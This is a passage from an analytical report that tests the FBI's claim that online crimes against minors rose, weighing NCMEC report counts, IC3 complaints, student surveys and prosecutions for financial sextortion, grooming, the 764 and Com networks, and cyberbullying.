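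Researchers could settle the question with surveys that put the same questions to young people of the same ages in 2024 and 2025. The questions would cover only the past 12 months, because lifetime questions mix new cases with old ones. Researchers would also ask whether the young people or a parent had reported the crime, and to whom. If the share of young people victimized rose about as fast as the complaints while the share of victims who reported stayed level, the FBI's reading would be right. If victimization stayed level and victims reported more often, reporting would explain the rise.

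Such a survey would need to be large. If 5 percent of teenagers experience sextortion in a year, about 430 respondents in each round would be enough to detect a doubling by the usual statistical standards. Detecting a 15 percent rise, close to what remains of the increase in extortion complaints after correcting for missing ages, would take about 14,000 in each round. Only about 700 of those respondents would be victims, and if 4 percent of the victims had gone to IC3, the researchers would have 28 cases from which to judge whether reporting had changed. They would do better to ask about reports to any authority or platform, and to compare the answers with IC3's complaints separately.

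## Sextortion and the evidence that it grew

Of the three drivers the FBI names, sextortion has the best evidence outside the FBI's tables. Most of that evidence concerns financial sextortion, in which the offender demands money. NCMEC has counted reports of this form since 2022. There is no comparable count for sextortion in which the offender demands more images, so the evidence that it grew is much weaker.

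### Two crimes under one name

An offender who wants images usually contacts a child under a false identity and moves the conversation to a private chat. Once the child trusts the offender, the offender brings up sexual pictures. After the child sends one, the offender threatens to show it to friends or family unless the child sends more. Each new picture gives the offender more to threaten with, so the abuse can continue for as long as the child complies. The early steps are grooming, a crime that is hard to separate from sextortion in practice.

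Financial sextortion follows the same steps but usually moves faster. According to NCMEC, offenders often use fake social media accounts to persuade teenage boys to send a nude or sexual image, then demand money immediately. They don't need a long relationship because one image is enough for the threat. Lauren Coffren (2025), who heads the NCMEC division for exploited children, told a Senate committee that for these offenders, sexually exploiting a child is now a step toward blackmail for money or toward further abuse, rather than the goal.

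NCMEC received more than 80,000 reports of sextortion in 2025, of which more than 50,000 were financial. The other 30,000 or so presumably include most cases in which the offender wanted images, and some in which the motive was unclear.

The FBI (2021) warned that sextortion complaints were rising and said it had received more than 16,000 in the first seven months of that year. Nearly half came from people aged 20 to 39, and people under 20 filed the fewest of any age group. By 2025 the under-20s ranked third of six age groups, close behind people in their thirties. The ranking would not have changed if reporting had simply risen equally at all ages, so either offenders turned toward younger victims, or young victims' willingness to report grew more than older victims' did.

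### Why victims stay silent and why paying rarely ends it

The threat works because the victim believes exposure would be catastrophic, and offenders encourage that belief. In a 2024 study with NCMEC, Thorn found offenders often tell victims the pictures will "ruin their life". Cybertip.ca, Canada's national hotline for online child sexual exploitation, reports that offenders commonly show a young person screenshots of their contacts, school or home address. To ask for help, the victim has to tell an adult about the picture the offender is threatening to reveal.

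*A Canadian Teen Was Blackmailed After Sending Nude Images* (2026), an investigation by the Associated Press and FRONTLINE, the American public television series, begins with a boy who paid a blackmailer $500. He spoke to the reporters after he turned 18, on condition that they not name him, and had still not discussed parts of the blackmail with his family.

Among members of the public who reported to NCMEC and whose relationship to the victim was known, 94 percent were the child victim or a parent, and most were the victims themselves (NCMEC, 2026). That is encouraging, but the data cover only reported cases, so they can't show what share of victims tell anyone.

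After paying, the Canadian teenager asked whether they were done, and the offender replied, "Not just yet." NCMEC says that paying or cooperating rarely stops the blackmail, and Cybertip.ca says that offenders respond by demanding more money or more pictures. The demands continue because the offender still has the image and now knows that the victim is frightened and can find money. Cybertip.ca has seen demands ranging from $9, all that one young person had in the bank, to $7,500, and says that offenders sometimes accept less when a victim can't pay.

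Hotlines may overestimate how often the demands continue, because a victim whose blackmailer stopped after one payment has less reason to call. The advice is still sound, since a victim cannot make the offender delete anything. NCMEC tells children to get help before deciding whether to pay. Its free service, Take It Down, gives participating platforms a digital fingerprint of an image so they can find and remove copies. In 2025 the service received more than 130,000 requests, covering more than 273,000 images and videos.

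### NCMEC's count of financial sextortion

NCMEC counted 10,731 reports of financial sextortion in 2022, the year it began tracking the crime, and 26,718 in 2023. Its later figures are rounded. Except for the 2025 figure, the daily averages below are the totals divided by the number of days.

| Year | Reports of financial sextortion | Average per day | Change in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 10,731 | 29 | |
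| 2023 | 26,718 | 73 | +149% |
| 2024 | more than 36,000 | 98 | +35% |
| 2025 | more than 50,000 | 137 | +37% |
| 2026, to August | more than 40,000 | 165 to 189 | |

The 2026 figure comes from Erika Kinetz of the Associated Press, who wrote that NCMEC had received more than 40,000 reports "by August". At that pace, the full-year total would be about 69,000 if she meant the start of the month, or about 60,000 if she meant the end. Either total would be a record, 20 to 38 percent above 2025.

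These figures are better evidence of growth than IC3's complaints in several ways. They cover a single crime against minors, go back to 2022, and don't depend on whether a complainant gave an age. Most of the reports come from technology companies, so the total also depends less on victims' willingness to come forward.

That last advantage is also the main weakness, because the number of reports can rise when companies look harder. Thorn found that Instagram alone had filed a clear majority of the sextortion reports Thorn studied, so a better detection tool at one company could raise the total. The figures for the first two years need particular care because NCMEC had only just begun to track financial sextortion in 2022. Its staff and the companies probably became better at recognizing it during the following year, which likely explains some of the 149 percent increase.

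The REPORT Act could also have raised the count from May 2024, since sextortion is part of online enticement. But a sudden jump in reporting under the act can't explain the increase in 2025. If the crime had stayed level through 2024 and 2025, and companies had begun reporting more on the day the act became law, NCMEC would have received reports at the 2025 rate of about 4,170 a month for the nearly eight months of 2024 after the act, or about 32,700 in all. That would leave only about 3,300 of the year's roughly 36,000 reports for the four months before the act, or about 800 a month. But NCMEC had already been receiving about 2,200 a month in 2023.

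If companies instead adapted slowly, over a year or more, the act could account for a larger part of the rise. But two other figures suggest that its effect on financial sextortion was limited. Reports of all online enticement grew 158 percent in 2025, more than four times as fast as reports of financial sextortion, so whatever inflated the wider category seems to have affected financial sextortion much less. Reports have also kept growing in 2026, after the act had already been in force for all of 2025.

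NCMEC's counts also have several smaller problems. A victim and a platform can both report the same case, and one offender can appear in many reports. The counts cover children around the world, and NCMEC's release doesn't give a separate U.S. total. If more foreign companies registered with NCMEC, or more children abroad became targets, the total would rise without any change for American children.

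Other factors lower the count. NCMEC says that offenders now move conversations more quickly to private and encrypted apps, some of which report little or nothing to it. The crime may therefore have grown even faster than the count, though nobody can measure how many cases on those apps go unreported.

### What reporters found in Nigeria

The AP and FRONTLINE investigation, published on November 17, 2026, is unusual because the reporters found a blackmailer. A Canadian teenager thought he was writing to a young woman, but the person blackmailing him was Ayomide, a student in Lagos in his early twenties. Ayomide gave the reporters the chat histories of some of his successful scams and said he felt bad about them but had to make money.

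People in Nigeria call online fraudsters "Yahoo Boys". Ayomide and others said they had learned from friends how to blackmail foreigners. Some beginners join what they call Hustle Kingdoms, houses where young men live and work under an experienced scammer who takes a share of their earnings. The investigation also describes universities as training grounds. More than 90 percent of Nigerian workers have no stable, formal job, and many of the young men treat fraud as temporary work until they can earn a living some other way. Adedeji Oyenuga, a criminologist at Lagos State University, told the reporters that Yahoo Boys are proud of the fraud rather than ashamed, but the head of Nigeria's Economic and Financial Crimes Commission has called them a national shame.

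The interviews are good evidence of how the business works and why it attracts recruits, but they can't show how much of the world's sextortion comes from Nigeria, because the reporters spoke only to men who were willing to talk. The FBI has traced many cases there. Thorn's study named Nigeria and Côte d'Ivoire as countries where offenders often operate, and *Meta removes 1.8 million 'sextortion' accounts from Nigeria, Ivory Coast* (2026), an AFP story carried by the Canadian broadcaster CP24, names the same two. These sources are not fully independent, because Meta owns Instagram, the source of most of the reports in Thorn's study. Offenders who prefer other platforms would be less visible in both. FRONTLINE reports that Interpol and the International Justice Mission, a nonprofit, say organized criminal groups in West Africa and Southeast Asia are taking an interest in sextortion. The nonprofit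 has traced reports of child sextortion to scam compounds in Cambodia, Laos and Myanmar.

Offenders collect the money through ordinary American services. Daily Sitka Sentinel's *Takeaways from the AP and FRONTLINE investigation into sextortion* (2026) describes two main routes, gift cards and the PayPal accounts of "money mules". Money mules are people who let criminals pass money through their accounts. Thorn also found that offenders favored gift cards and the payment service Cash App. This fits the FBI's figures for minors, who paid by gift card more often than by any other method.

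PayPal told the AP that it invests heavily in detecting suspicious activity and had deleted three mule accounts that the reporters identified. Three accounts are weak evidence of how well its systems work in general.

The investigation also used unpublished data from Cybertip.ca on TikTok. In 2025 TikTok began to let users exchange images in direct messages, and reports of financial sextortion on the platform then rose steeply. The timing suggests that the new feature gave offenders an opening, but some of the increase could be cases that Cybertip.ca would earlier have recorded under a different platform. Before the change, an offender who met a victim on TikTok had to move to another app to get a picture, and the victim might have named that app in the report. The number of TikTok reports is probably modest, since Cybertip.ca receives about six sextortion reports a day, or some 2,200 a year,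 across all platforms.

TikTok replied that it reminds users to share images only with people they trust, and that it is less attractive to offenders because its messages are not end-to-end encrypted. It may be less attractive than encrypted apps, but that doesn't address the rise in reports on TikTok in the Canadian data.

The AP cites the TikTok figures in arguing that more privacy online has made teenagers more vulnerable, but the figures are weak evidence for this because the change on TikTok was to the ability to send pictures, and TikTok can still read the messages. The case against encryption rests on the fall in company reports after Meta encrypted Facebook Messenger. Meta told the AP that it knew of the child safety concerns and waited to encrypt Messenger until it had safety features that work in encrypted chats.

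Two and a half weeks after the investigation appeared, Meta (2026) announced that, working with law enforcement, it had removed more than 1.8 million suspected sextortion accounts in three months, or roughly 20,000 a day. The figure counts accounts, so it doesn't show how many offenders or victims there were. One person can open many accounts and replace each one that Meta closes, and the accounts may have targeted adults as well as children. The announcement is evidence of how hard Meta was looking, and if Meta also reports more of what it finds, NCMEC's total for 2026 will rise for that reason as well.

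### The case of Jordan DeMay

Jordan DeMay, a 17-year-old high school student in Marquette, Michigan, died by suicide on March 25, 2022, after offenders in Nigeria blackmailed him over a sexual image. The case became one of the best-documented prosecutions for financial sextortion.

The offenders included two brothers from Lagos, Samuel and Samson Ogoshi. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Ogoshi Brothers Sentenced To Lengthy Prison Terms In Sextortion Scheme*, they targeted more than 100 other victims. They posed as young women on hacked social media accounts and threatened to send victims' pictures to family and friends unless the victims paid.

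Nigeria extradited the brothers in August 2023. Prosecutors accused them of extorting many young men and teenage boys, and also charged Samuel Ogoshi with causing DeMay's death, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Two Nigerian Men Extradited To The United States* (2023). In April 2024 both men pleaded guilty to conspiring to sexually exploit minors, which carries 15 to 30 years in prison (U.S. Department of Justice, 2024). In September 2024 a federal judge sentenced each of them to 17.5 years in prison, followed by five years of supervised release.

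The judge said investigators had identified 38 other victims, 13 of them minors, according to the local newspaper, The Mining Journal (2024). Some of the extortion took place after the brothers knew that DeMay had died. The judge reduced their sentences because they had cooperated with the authorities and volunteered information about other people running similar schemes in Nigeria.

About a third of the identified victims were minors, which suggests that the brothers targeted young men and boys in general. This also helps explain why IC3's sextortion figures include so many people in their twenties. More than 60 victims remained unidentified even after an international investigation with cooperating defendants. If the same is true of other schemes, a count of known victims will miss most of the people affected.

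The case took about two and a half years from DeMay's death to the sentences. Even so, local police were not used to overseas cases getting that far. Marquette County's sheriff, Greg Zyburt, said of earlier complaints about scams that "once it's overseas, it's pretty much dead". Prosecutions have since become more common. Haberler's *Meta'dan cinsel şantaj çetelerine darbe!* (2026), a Deutsche Welle report on a Turkish news site, says the US Justice Department has announced dozens of arrests and sentences in cases linked to children's deaths. That is still few compared with more than 50,000 reports in a year, and FRONTLINE notes that police never solve most of these crimes.

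### Deaths

NCMEC knows of at least three dozen teenage boys in the United States who died by suicide after financial sextortion. Paul Raffile, a cybersecurity analyst who keeps his own count, told the AP and FRONTLINE that he had counted more than 60 such deaths worldwide among people under 18 since the end of 2021.

Both are minimums. NCMEC can include only the deaths it learns about, and a family may never discover that someone had been threatening their child. The count also can't show whether deaths are becoming more frequent. NCMEC's figure was at least 36 in May 2025, and its report on all of 2025 still gives "at least three dozen". That could mean there were few new deaths, or that NCMEC had not updated the number.

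The researchers who ran the surveys of American students also found that sextorted teenagers were nine times more likely to attempt suicide. The association is strong, but a survey of this kind can't establish how much of it the extortion caused. Teenagers who were already isolated or depressed may be easier for offenders to reach. The deaths that investigators have examined, including DeMay's, leave little doubt that the threats can directly cause a crisis, sometimes very quickly.

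NCMEC tells victims that the blackmailer is to blame, even if the child made a choice they regret, and that there is a way out. In the United States, anyone in a suicidal crisis can call or text 988.

### Stolen images

On August 10, 2026, IC3 published an FBI warning about offenders who break into the social media and personal accounts of adults and minors to steal intimate images, whereas most sextortion warnings are about victims who sent a picture to the wrong person. The offenders post the stolen images in online forums or sell them on criminal marketplaces, usually without the victim's knowledge and often with the victim's name, date of birth and contact details. Victims may then face harassment, stalking or sextortion, sometimes from people who had no part in the theft.

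Some of these offenders guess passwords or PINs, which requires no contact with the victim. Others send messages that appear to come from a platform's customer service and trick the victim into giving up access. Neither method involves flirtation, false friendship or a request for a picture, so a teenager who took an intimate photo and never sent it to anyone could still become a victim.

The usual advice offers little protection against someone who has the account's password. In June, for example, the FBI's Jacksonville office told children to keep their accounts private and ignore strangers, News4Jax reported, which helps against someone with a false profile. The August warning instead recommends strong, unique passwords, a second login step, and keeping sensitive images off social media and other storage accessible online. An offender may not need a real image either. Cybertip.ca's *Online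 Harms* lists an October 2026 alert about the growing use of AI-made fakes in sextortion.

The FBI gives no number of victims. It has opened a separate online form for people whose images offenders stole, which asks whether the person was under 18 in the pictures and how the offender got them. The FBI says the answers will help it understand the scope of the problem, so the warning is evidence that the method exists, but not that it is common or growing. The form may also make it harder to compare the 2026 complaint figures with those for 2025. If some victims use it instead of filing an ordinary IC3 complaint, the 2026 figures could miss them. If it brings in people who would never have filed a complaint, the FBI will learn of more cases even if crime has not increased.

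### How well the evidence supports the FBI

The FBI is very probably right that sextortion of minors has grown, at least where the offender wants money. Reports to NCMEC rose almost fivefold between 2022 and 2025. If the crime itself had stayed level, the share of cases that companies and families reported would have had to rise almost fivefold too. A change that large is possible, as the jump in trafficking reports under the REPORT Act showed. But the growth in sextortion reports began before that act and continued after its first full year. The student surveys, which don't depend on reports, also found that the share of victims had tripled over about a decade. It is hard to think of a change in reporting that would produce both results.

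The size of the increase in any one year is less certain. NCMEC's 37 percent increase for 2025 is more believable than the doubling of young people's extortion complaints to IC3, because much of that doubling comes from better recording of ages. But NCMEC's figure covers reports worldwide, so the increase among American children could have been smaller or larger.

The evidence does not settle whether sextortion for images has grown. NCMEC's total of 80,000 sextortion reports covers a single year, and the student survey's figures showing an increase do not separate the two motives. Offenders who want images also tend to work more slowly and stay in contact with a child for longer, so the evidence on grooming is the best place to look for a trend.

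## Online grooming and violent networks

The FBI's tables contain little evidence about grooming. The one crime type based on false relationships, Confidence/Romance, has only 57 complaints from minors. NCMEC counted 1.4 million reports of online enticement in 2025, but that category covers much more than grooming.

### How grooming proceeds

Grooming tends to start with an offender paying attention to a child in places where children already spend time, such as games, social media and messaging apps. A March 2025 IC3 warning about violent networks described offenders who build trust or a romantic relationship, then manipulate the child into increasingly harmful behavior that leaves the child ashamed and isolated. An isolated child is less likely to tell anyone and may come to depend on the offender. In NCMEC's *Spike in online crimes against children a "wake-up call"* (2025), a mother said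 her daughter replied "I love you, too!" to praise from a person who had made her hurt herself.

Some offenders who groom children online want sexual pictures or a sexual conversation, some want to meet the child, and others sell or trade the child's images. NCMEC counts all of these as enticement. It also sees adults who offer children money for pictures and later for sex in person, but it describes these cases under child sex trafficking, so similar conduct can end up in either category.

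Grooming is slower than financial sextortion, which mostly targets teenage boys for quick money. An offender who wants continued access to a child has a reason to stay friendly for weeks, which limits how many children one person can groom at once unless AI chat tools take over some of the conversation. Grooming should therefore be harder to expand quickly, yet reports of enticement grew much faster than reports of financial sextortion in 2025. This is a reason to look closely at how companies report enticement.

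The warning signs also differ. A boy being blackmailed for money may need cash within hours. IC3 tells families of children caught up in violent networks to look for a new online friend whom the child seems infatuated with or afraid of, anonymous gifts, withdrawal from activities, and changes in sleep or eating. Many teenagers are moody and sleep poorly, so the gifts and the fear are probably more telling. The FBI's Philadelphia office added in September 2026 that children should know they can refuse a request for explicit images even from someone they trust, according to IANS's *US: FBI reports 85 pc rise in 'nihilistic' extremism cases* (2026). This advice suits grooming better than warnings about strangers, because by the time the request comes, the child no longer sees the offender as a stranger.

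### What the enticement reports can show

NCMEC gives the 2025 rise in enticement reports as 158 percent on one page and 156 percent on another, a difference that could come from rounding. Either figure implies about 540,000 reports in 2024.

Of the 1.4 million reports, more than 80,000 (roughly 6 percent) were about sextortion, and more than 800 (about one in 1,750) involved an offender who traveled to meet a child. NCMEC doesn't break down the remaining 1.3 million. A single sexual message could meet its definition of enticement before any relationship exists, and the recipient could be an adult posing as a child, so the total is a poor measure of how many children offenders groomed.

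It is also a worldwide total, and most CyberTipline reports concern users outside the United States. If the known US share of all reports, 9 percent, also held for enticement, about 126,000 of these reports would concern US users, which is still nearly ten times the number of complaints minors filed with IC3.

NCMEC doesn't estimate how much of the 2025 increase came from the REPORT Act, which made enticement reports compulsory in May 2024, but its half-year figures help show the law's effect. The January to June figures below come from NCMEC. The July to December figures are rough estimates, made by subtracting the first half from the annual total, because NCMEC rounds most of its annual totals.

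| Reports to NCMEC | Online enticement | Child sex trafficking | Financial sextortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–June 2024 | 292,951 | 5,976 | 13,842 |
| July–December 2024 | about 250,000 | about 20,000 | about 22,000 |
| January–June 2025 | 518,720 | 62,891 | 23,593 |
| July–December 2025 | about 880,000 | about 45,000 | about 26,000 |

Trafficking reports roughly tripled in the first full half-year under the act, tripled again, and then fell back, as one would expect after a new legal duty. Enticement reports, however, fell slightly in the second half of 2024, when companies were already under the new duty, then doubled in early 2025 and were still rising steeply at the end of that year. If the increase had come only from cases companies already knew about but hadn't reported, it should have come sooner.

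The act can still explain much of the increase if companies took a year or more to adapt. NCMEC published guidelines in 2024 to help them comply, and large platforms may have needed time to write new rules, train reviewers and build tools to detect suspicious conversations. Five companies sent more than 75 percent of all CyberTipline reports in 2025, so a new system at one of them could change the total by hundreds of thousands of reports.

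A change in company reporting probably contributed to the rise in enticement reports in the second half of 2025. In the first half, enticement reports were 77 percent above the year before and financial sextortion reports were 70 percent above. In the second half, enticement reports were about three and a half times the year-earlier level, while financial sextortion reports were up by only about a fifth. The two crimes take place on many of the same platforms and often begin in the same way, so it is hard to see why grooming alone would suddenly surge. A more plausible explanation is that a company started reporting many more sexual messages sent to children.

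The act cannot explain the number of reports NCMEC was receiving before it passed. It became law about 70 percent of the way through the first half of 2024. If reports arrived evenly over those six months, companies and the public had sent about 200,000 by then, nearly all without any legal duty to do so. The growth in enticement reports before the act is better evidence of a real increase than the jump in 2025.

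### 764 and The Com

In its chapter on minors, the FBI names only one group of offenders, 764, which it calls a violent online group. It says 764 coerces children into self-harm, animal cruelty and suicidal acts on live stream, and that victims have sometimes died. "Network" is a better word than "group", because 764 has subgroups and offshoots with their own names and leaders.

In the Department of Justice's April 2025 press release *Leaders of 764 Arrested and Charged for Operating Global Child Exploitation Enterprise*, prosecutors described a network that seeks to destroy civilized society by corrupting and exploiting vulnerable people, often minors. They called its goals accelerationist, meaning that members want to hasten social collapse. The FBI calls this nihilistic violent extremism. Not everyone involved cares about the ideology. According to IC3's March warning, motives vary widely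 from person to person and also include sexual gratification, social status and a sense of belonging.

The abuse starts with grooming and turns into blackmail. Once members have a compromising picture or video, they threaten to show it to the child's family and friends, publish the child's personal details, or make a false emergency call to send armed police to the home. They use these threats to demand sexual material or acts of self-harm. Members then share recordings within the network, which gives them status and more material for blackmail.

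According to IC3, victims are usually between 10 and 17, though some have been as young as 9. Many offenders look for girls and for children with depression, eating disorders or suicidal thoughts. A child who is already struggling may welcome the attention, and adults may blame later changes in behavior on the existing illness.

The FBI had already described such groups in *Violent Online Groups Extort Minors to Self-Harm*, published in September 2023. It said they controlled children through extreme fear and wanted some of them to die by suicide on a live stream. The March 2025 warning reported a "sharp increase" in this activity but gave no figure. It also listed IC3, local FBI offices and NCMEC as places for victims to report. Some families may have filed with IC3 because they read the warning, which would have added to the 2025 count.

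In July 2025 the FBI (2025) warned about The Com, short for The Community, a much wider collection of online networks. The FBI estimated that The Com has thousands of current or recent members, most of them aged 11 to 25. Many speak English, and they meet on gaming sites and social media. Their crimes range from stealing cryptocurrency and attacking company networks to sextorting minors and committing physical violence.

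The FBI divides The Com into three parts, though members often belong to more than one. Hacker Com commits computer crimes, and IRL ("in real life") Com arranges violence. Extortion Com exploits minors, particularly girls, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Exposes The Com's Criminal Activities and Involvement of Minors*. The methods of 764 closely match those of Extortion Com.

Many members of The Com are themselves minors. The FBI says that some members recruit young Americans to commit crimes, in the mistaken belief that US courts can't prosecute minors. NCMEC describes violent groups pushing children to exploit other children. A child can therefore be both victim and offender, and may fear being prosecuted if they report the abuse.

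### Investigations and sentences

The FBI's figures suggest that its investigations have increased, but they don't all count the same thing. The bureau had more than 250 investigations into 764 in May 2025, according to ABC News' *FBI has opened 250 investigations tied to violent online network '764'* (2025). By December, it reported more than 350 into 764 and similar groups, according to *Prosecuting Nihilistic Violent Extremism* (2025), a paper from NCITE, a US counterterrorism research center. In a letter to parents in February 2026, the FBI said that it was investigating more than 350 people and that all 56 of its field offices were involved. The letter, reported by Phillips (2026) in *FBI sounds new alarm on nihilistic violent extremist groups targeting children*, again warned of a "sharp increase".

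ABC News' *'Most prolific' member of online extremist network 764 sentenced to 77 years* (2026) reported more than 450 open cases of nihilistic violent extremism in August 2026, nearly twice as many as a year before. In November, FBI deputy director Christopher Raia told a House committee that the bureau had more than 1,474 pending cases, about 85 percent more than earlier in the year, IANS reported.

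The number of cases is unlikely to have tripled in three months. An 85 percent increase to 1,474 also implies about 800 cases at the start, more than twice what the FBI had reported in December. Raia's figure probably includes preliminary inquiries or a wider range of extremists, some of whom may have nothing to do with children. The August and November statements agree, however, that cases nearly doubled in about a year.

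That growth comes partly from the FBI's own efforts. It has set up a dedicated unit of specialists in counterterrorism and in crimes against children, and agents who look harder will open more cases. Because investigations are long, the number of pending cases can also rise even if new ones arrive at a steady rate. Still, agents need some sign of a crime to open a case, so hundreds of cases are good evidence that the problem extends well beyond a few notorious offenders.

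A federal court sentenced Kyle Spitze, a 27-year-old from Tennessee, to 77 years in prison in August 2026, the longest federal sentence so far for an associate of 764. Prosecutors said Spitze met a 12-year-old girl on social media, flattered her and told her she was his girlfriend, as he told many others. After persuading her to send sexual videos, he threatened her and demanded that she hurt herself. Prosecutors said two of his victims died by suicide.

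Spitze claimed online to have groomed more than 2,600 victims. The number may be inflated, since members of these networks gain status from the harm they do, but even a tenth of it would be about 260 people. By comparison, the Justice Department's April 2025 case against two alleged leaders of 764 involved allegations about at least eight minors.

In another case, a judge sentenced 19-year-old Alexis Aldair Chavez of San Antonio to 40 years in prison for racketeering and the sexual exploitation of children. Chavez was a leader of 8884, a network related to 764, according to the Department of Justice's *Nihilistic Violent Extremist Sentenced to 40 Years in Prison in San Antonio*.

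Canada was the first country to list 764 as a terrorist entity. According to NCITE, the lack of a similar listing in the United States limits the charges that prosecutors can bring. They can still win very long sentences under other laws, as both cases show. But those laws also cover offenders with no link to 764, so court statistics are unlikely to show clearly how many convictions involve 764.

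### Few reports, extreme harm

NCMEC separately counts reports of what it calls sadistic online exploitation, in which violent groups or individuals push children to harm themselves or others. It received more than 3,000 such reports in 2025, up more than 125 percent. It received 1,093 in the first half of the year, compared with 508 in the first half of 2024, so well over half of the 2025 reports came after June.

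NCMEC attributes the increase largely to better reporting by companies, even though it wants the public to take the threat seriously. The count is therefore weak evidence that the abuse itself doubled. Companies may have learned to recognize the networks' names and symbols, perhaps with the help of the FBI's warnings, and started reporting cases they would once have classified as self-harm or missed.

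Only about one in 7,000 CyberTipline reports in 2025 concerned sadistic exploitation. If the US share of these was the same as for all reports, about 270 came from the United States, equal to 2 percent of the number of complaints that minors filed with IC3. The real US share is probably higher, because these networks operate largely in English. Even so, the 764 network is far too small to account for much of the rise the FBI describes. The FBI discusses 764 immediately after the sentence about a "serious rise", so readers could easily assume that the network explains much of it.

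Report counts are a poor guide to how much attention the networks deserve, because a report about a sexual message that a child ignored counts the same as one about a child whose life is in danger. NCMEC passed more than 53,000 reports to police in 2025 as urgent or involving a child in imminent danger. At most about 6 percent of those involved sadistic exploitation, but in many of these cases a delay of a few hours could be fatal. The FBI has good reason to warn parents about 764, provided parents don't take it for the typical danger their children face online.

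### How well the evidence supports grooming as a driver

Grooming has probably increased, but the evidence is weaker than for financial sextortion. Enticement reports were rising quickly before the REPORT Act, and better detection is unlikely to be the only reason. The jump in 2025 provides little further evidence, because its timing and its size relative to sextortion suggest changes at the companies. Reports and investigations of the violent networks both roughly doubled, but in both cases the people counting were also searching more actively.

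No repeated survey shows whether grooming is becoming more common. The University of New Hampshire researchers asked about it only once, and there is nothing comparable to the student surveys on sextortion. For the same reason, it is unclear whether sextortion for images has grown.

Grooming is also hard to treat as a separate driver of complaints. A child who believes they are in a relationship doesn't see a crime to report. The family is more likely to contact the FBI once the threats begin, when the complaint is about sextortion. Grooming could therefore have become much more common without adding many grooming complaints to IC3's count.

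## Cyberbullying and the evidence that it grew

A bullied teenager, unlike a groomed one, usually knows that something is wrong but has little reason to tell the FBI. In its chapter on minors, the FBI names cyberbullying as a driver of the rise but gives no figure for it. The tables include only two crime types close to cyberbullying, the general categories Harassment/Stalking and Threats of Violence.

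### What the two crime types cover

Months of insults in a group chat fit the Harassment/Stalking category, which requires repeated conduct. The category also covers conduct that would make a reasonable person fear for someone's safety or suffer substantial emotional distress. Other common forms of bullying fit the FBI's categories poorly. Classmates who leave someone out of every group chat have not sent that person anything. A fake account in the victim's name is not obviously Identity Theft, because the FBI defines that as involving fraud or deception, typically for economic gain.

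The Threats of Violence category would include a classmate's threat to beat someone up after school, but also a stranger's threat during an online game.

Minors filed 1,304 complaints under the two types in 2025. Even if all of them concerned bullying, they would make up a tenth of minors' complaints and equal about a quarter of the number for extortion.

### Why most bullying never reaches the FBI

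No federal law makes bullying a crime in itself. State bullying laws mostly govern what policies schools adopt. If the bullying is about a student's race, sex or disability, federal civil rights law can require the school to act.

Federal prosecutors can charge people with stalking someone online or sending threats across state lines. The stalking law requires a pattern of conduct and an intent to harass, intimidate or do worse, which excludes much ordinary cruelty. Federal law also generally leaves offenders under 18 to the states, with exceptions for some serious crimes and for cases that a state can't or won't take. A complaint to the FBI about one ninth grader bullying another would therefore seldom lead to a federal case.

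Families can also get faster help from a school, which can separate two students the next morning, or from a platform, which can remove a post. IC3 does not investigate complaints. The FBI's sentence about "cybercrimes targeting minors" therefore includes behavior that is mostly not a federal crime and that most families would report elsewhere.

### A survey that shows a steep rise

The Cyberbullying Research Center defines cyberbullying as willful and repeated harm inflicted through computers, phones and other devices. Its surveys, which also track sextortion, ask middle and high school students about cyberbullying in the past 30 days and over their lifetimes. *Cyber Bullying Statistics for 2026* (2026), a summary by the software company Swif, reports that the 2025 survey had a sample of 3,466 and found the highest rates the Center has recorded in nearly two decades.

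The share of students who had ever experienced cyberbullying rose from 33.6 percent in 2016 to 58.2 percent in 2025, according to *Cyberbullying Statistics*, a compilation by the security company Bright Defense. The share who had experienced it in the past 30 days rose from 16.5 to 32.7 percent, and the share who admitted to bullying others rose from 5 or 6 percent to 16.1 percent. The offender rate therefore more than doubled and the 30-day victim rate nearly doubled, though *Fast Facts*, from the security professionals' association ASIS International, describes both victim and offender rates as having more than doubled in a decade.

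The 30-day figure is more useful here because the lifetime figure mixes new cases with old. Part of the rise is recent, as the 30-day figure grew by nearly a quarter in two years, from 26.5 percent in the Center's 2023 survey (also reported by Exploding Topics, a website about trends) to 32.7 percent. Chance would rarely produce a six-point gap in surveys of several thousand students.

### A survey that doesn't

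The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) runs the Youth Risk Behavior Survey (YRBS) every two years among a nationally representative sample of students in grades 9 to 12. The *2025 Standard High School YRBS* defines bullying as one or more students teasing, threatening, spreading rumors about or physically hurting another student "over and over again". Friendly teasing or fighting between students of about equal strength doesn't count. The survey then asks whether the student has been "electronically bullied" in the past 12 months, including through texting, Instagram, Facebook or other social media.

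In 2023, 16 percent of students said they had been cyberbullied, according to the Butler Eagle, a Pennsylvania newspaper. The rate has been 15 or 16 percent in every survey round since 2013, according to CDC's *YRBS 2023 Data Summary Trend Report*, while phones and social media became a much larger part of teenagers' lives.

CDC's *2023 Youth Risk Behavior Survey Results* reports that the share of students bullied at school rose from 15 percent in 2021 to 19 percent in 2023, and does not list electronic bullying among the changes. Many students had spent part of the 12 months covered by the 2021 survey at home because of the pandemic, which probably explains much of the increase at school. But a survey that detected this increase should also have detected a doubling of online bullying.

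The 2025 round would be the most useful for testing the FBI's claim, but CDC gave bullying little prominence when it published the results. The highlights of CDC's *Youth Health in Focus* (2026) do not mention any rise or fall in electronic bullying. This is only weak evidence that the rate stayed level, because the highlights cover only selected findings. Education Week's *CDC's Latest Youth Behavior Report Offers a Narrower Look at Teen Health* explains that the report focuses on topics such as diet, exercise and sleep and largely leaves out national findings on violence, though many of the omitted measures are in the data on CDC's website.

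### How the question changes the rate

The Center's 30-day rate is about twice CDC's 12-month rate. It should be lower, because a student bullied in the past 30 days has also been bullied in the past 12 months. The Center's sample includes middle school students, but the difference in ages is too small to explain a gap that large. Most of the gap must come from how the surveys define bullying and find their respondents.

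CDC's definition of bullying covers only repeated behavior by other students. Students read it immediately before they answer, so someone harassed by strangers in a game might reasonably answer no. The question also mentions Instagram and Facebook but no newer service. Stable wording makes the survey rounds comparable, but the survey could miss some of the growth if bullying has moved to places that students don't think of as social media, such as game chats.

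The rate is far higher when students are asked about specific acts. Hinduja and Patchin (2025), who run the Center's surveys, asked nearly 2,700 students about particular forms of cyberbullying, and nearly nine in ten had experienced at least one. According to Thompson (2025), in *9 In 10 U.S. Teens Have Been Cyberbullied*, hurtful comments were the most common, at 56 percent, followed by exclusion from group chats at 53 percent, and 38 percent of students had received direct threats. Many students evidently report these acts but would not call themselves victims of cyberbullying.

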